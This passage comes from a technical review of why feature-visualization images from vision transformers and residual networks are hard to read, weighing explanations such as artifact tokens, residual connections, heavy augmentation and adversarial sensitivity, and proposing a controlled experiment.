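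- *ElasticDino* (2026) looked for flat regions in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found suitable ones in about 10 percent. Artifacts shared between feature channels were concentrated there. It names positional encodings as a significant contributor, because they are the only input that varies inside a region of constant colour.

A fair test of registers requires visualizing the same units with and without the artifacts. Comparing a model trained with registers to one trained without them would also pick up every other difference between their weights. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reduces those differences by adding registers to a trained ViT and training this copy to match the original, but the weights still change. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) allows a cleaner comparison by finding the neurons that create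 the high-norm tokens and editing their activations while the model runs, without retraining. One could run the optimizer twice on the same weights, with the edit on and off, and attribute any difference between the images to the edit.

### Residual networks without attention

Fel and colleagues report that the 2017 recipe fails on ResNet50V2 as well as on a ViT, and that interpretable images were scarce for networks newer than VGG. ResNet50V2 is convolutional, so patches, tokens and global attention can't explain the failure there. The remaining candidates are depth, residual connections and the training procedure, which the two networks share to some degree.

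Style transfer provides indirect evidence about residual connections. VGG reproduces the style of a painting better than a ResNet does, and *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021) traces this to the way a standard ResNet block computes its output:

```
F_l = ReLU( F_{l−1} + R_l(F_{l−1}) )
```

A channel whose activation is already large stays large unless the residual R is strongly negative. Over many blocks, a few channels come to dominate and the activations become more peaked. Smoothing the activations with a softmax before comparing them counteracts this peakedness. *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024) tests several kinds of smoothing on a ResNet.

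Extending this to activation maximization is again conjecture. A few dominant channels could carry most of the gradient, leaving the optimizer little to use from the others. But the 2021 paper notes that the pressure to grow would be smaller if both terms of the sum could be negative. Both can be negative in ResNet50V2, which has no ReLU after the addition, and in a ViT. The mechanism should therefore be weaker in exactly the networks where Fel and colleagues saw the recipe fail.

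Depth and residual connections don't rule out readable images. Engstrom and colleagues got readable images from a robust ResNet-50, which has both. Zhu and Cangelosi got recognizable ladybugs and pineapples from an ordinary ResNet50V2, with coherent object parts in its deeper blocks, so whether this architecture fails depends on the classes and settings. Optimizing through the 40 blocks of V-JEPA 2 also produced faces once fine detail was excluded from the images.

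The training recipe has received less attention. Vision transformers and many recent convolutional networks train with heavy augmentation, including MixUp, which blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another. A network trained this way might give a high class score to an image of scattered, overlapping fragments, and many failed visualizations look like that. This is speculation, but it is easy to test. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12, DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-T without adversarial images under both a heavy and a light recipe. The light recipe lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. They didn't visualize these pairs of networks, but doing so would show whether heavy augmentation alone makes visualizations worse.

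### Comparing the explanations

The table sets out what supports each explanation and marks those whose link to unreadable images is still conjecture.

| Explanation | Evidence | Tested on transformers? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much fine detail | Measured in the class images of a ViT, but several causes could produce it | Yes | Fix the magnitudes or cap the frequencies |
| Crowded layers | Feed-forward neurons gave better images than queries in one ViT, but the nonlinearity differs too | Yes | Feed-forward neurons or SAE features |
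| Best image unlike typical ones | Proof for a Gaussian, and higher ratings for sampled images | No, apparently only on a ConvNeXt | Sample with a diffusion model |
| Sensitivity to tiny changes | Ordinary and robust versions of the same network differ sharply | Yes, for classes and captions | Robust training, or averaging over noise |
| Patch grid | Blocky gradients, but an ordinary XCiT fails without sharp patch borders | Yes, judged by eye | Random shifts |
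| Pooling over tokens | Conjecture; the one comparison found more repetition in a small convolutional network | Without varying the pooling | Maximize fewer tokens |
| Artifact tokens | Conjecture; the evidence concerns feature maps | Feature maps only | Registers, or editing the responsible neurons |
| Depth and residual connections | Conjecture; some ResNets fail, but a robust ResNet-50 doesn't | Not separately | Activation smoothing, tried only in style transfer |

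Sensitivity has the best support, because it is the only explanation for which researchers changed one factor, kept the architecture and saw unreadable images become readable. It also fits the human data, in which optimized images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people more than those from most other networks. But architecture may also contribute, since it can affect which meaningless patterns the gradient favours, and a ViT's patches could make those patterns grid-like.

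An experiment could largely separate the effects of architecture and training by training a plain ViT and a ResNet-50 with the same data and augmentations, each once normally and once adversarially. Raters who don't know which network produced each image would then judge images for the same classes and for randomly chosen hidden units. If the robust ViT still gave worse images than the robust ResNet, the next step would be to vary its patches, pooling or artifact tokens. If the two did equally well, most of the difficulty would come from ordinary training.
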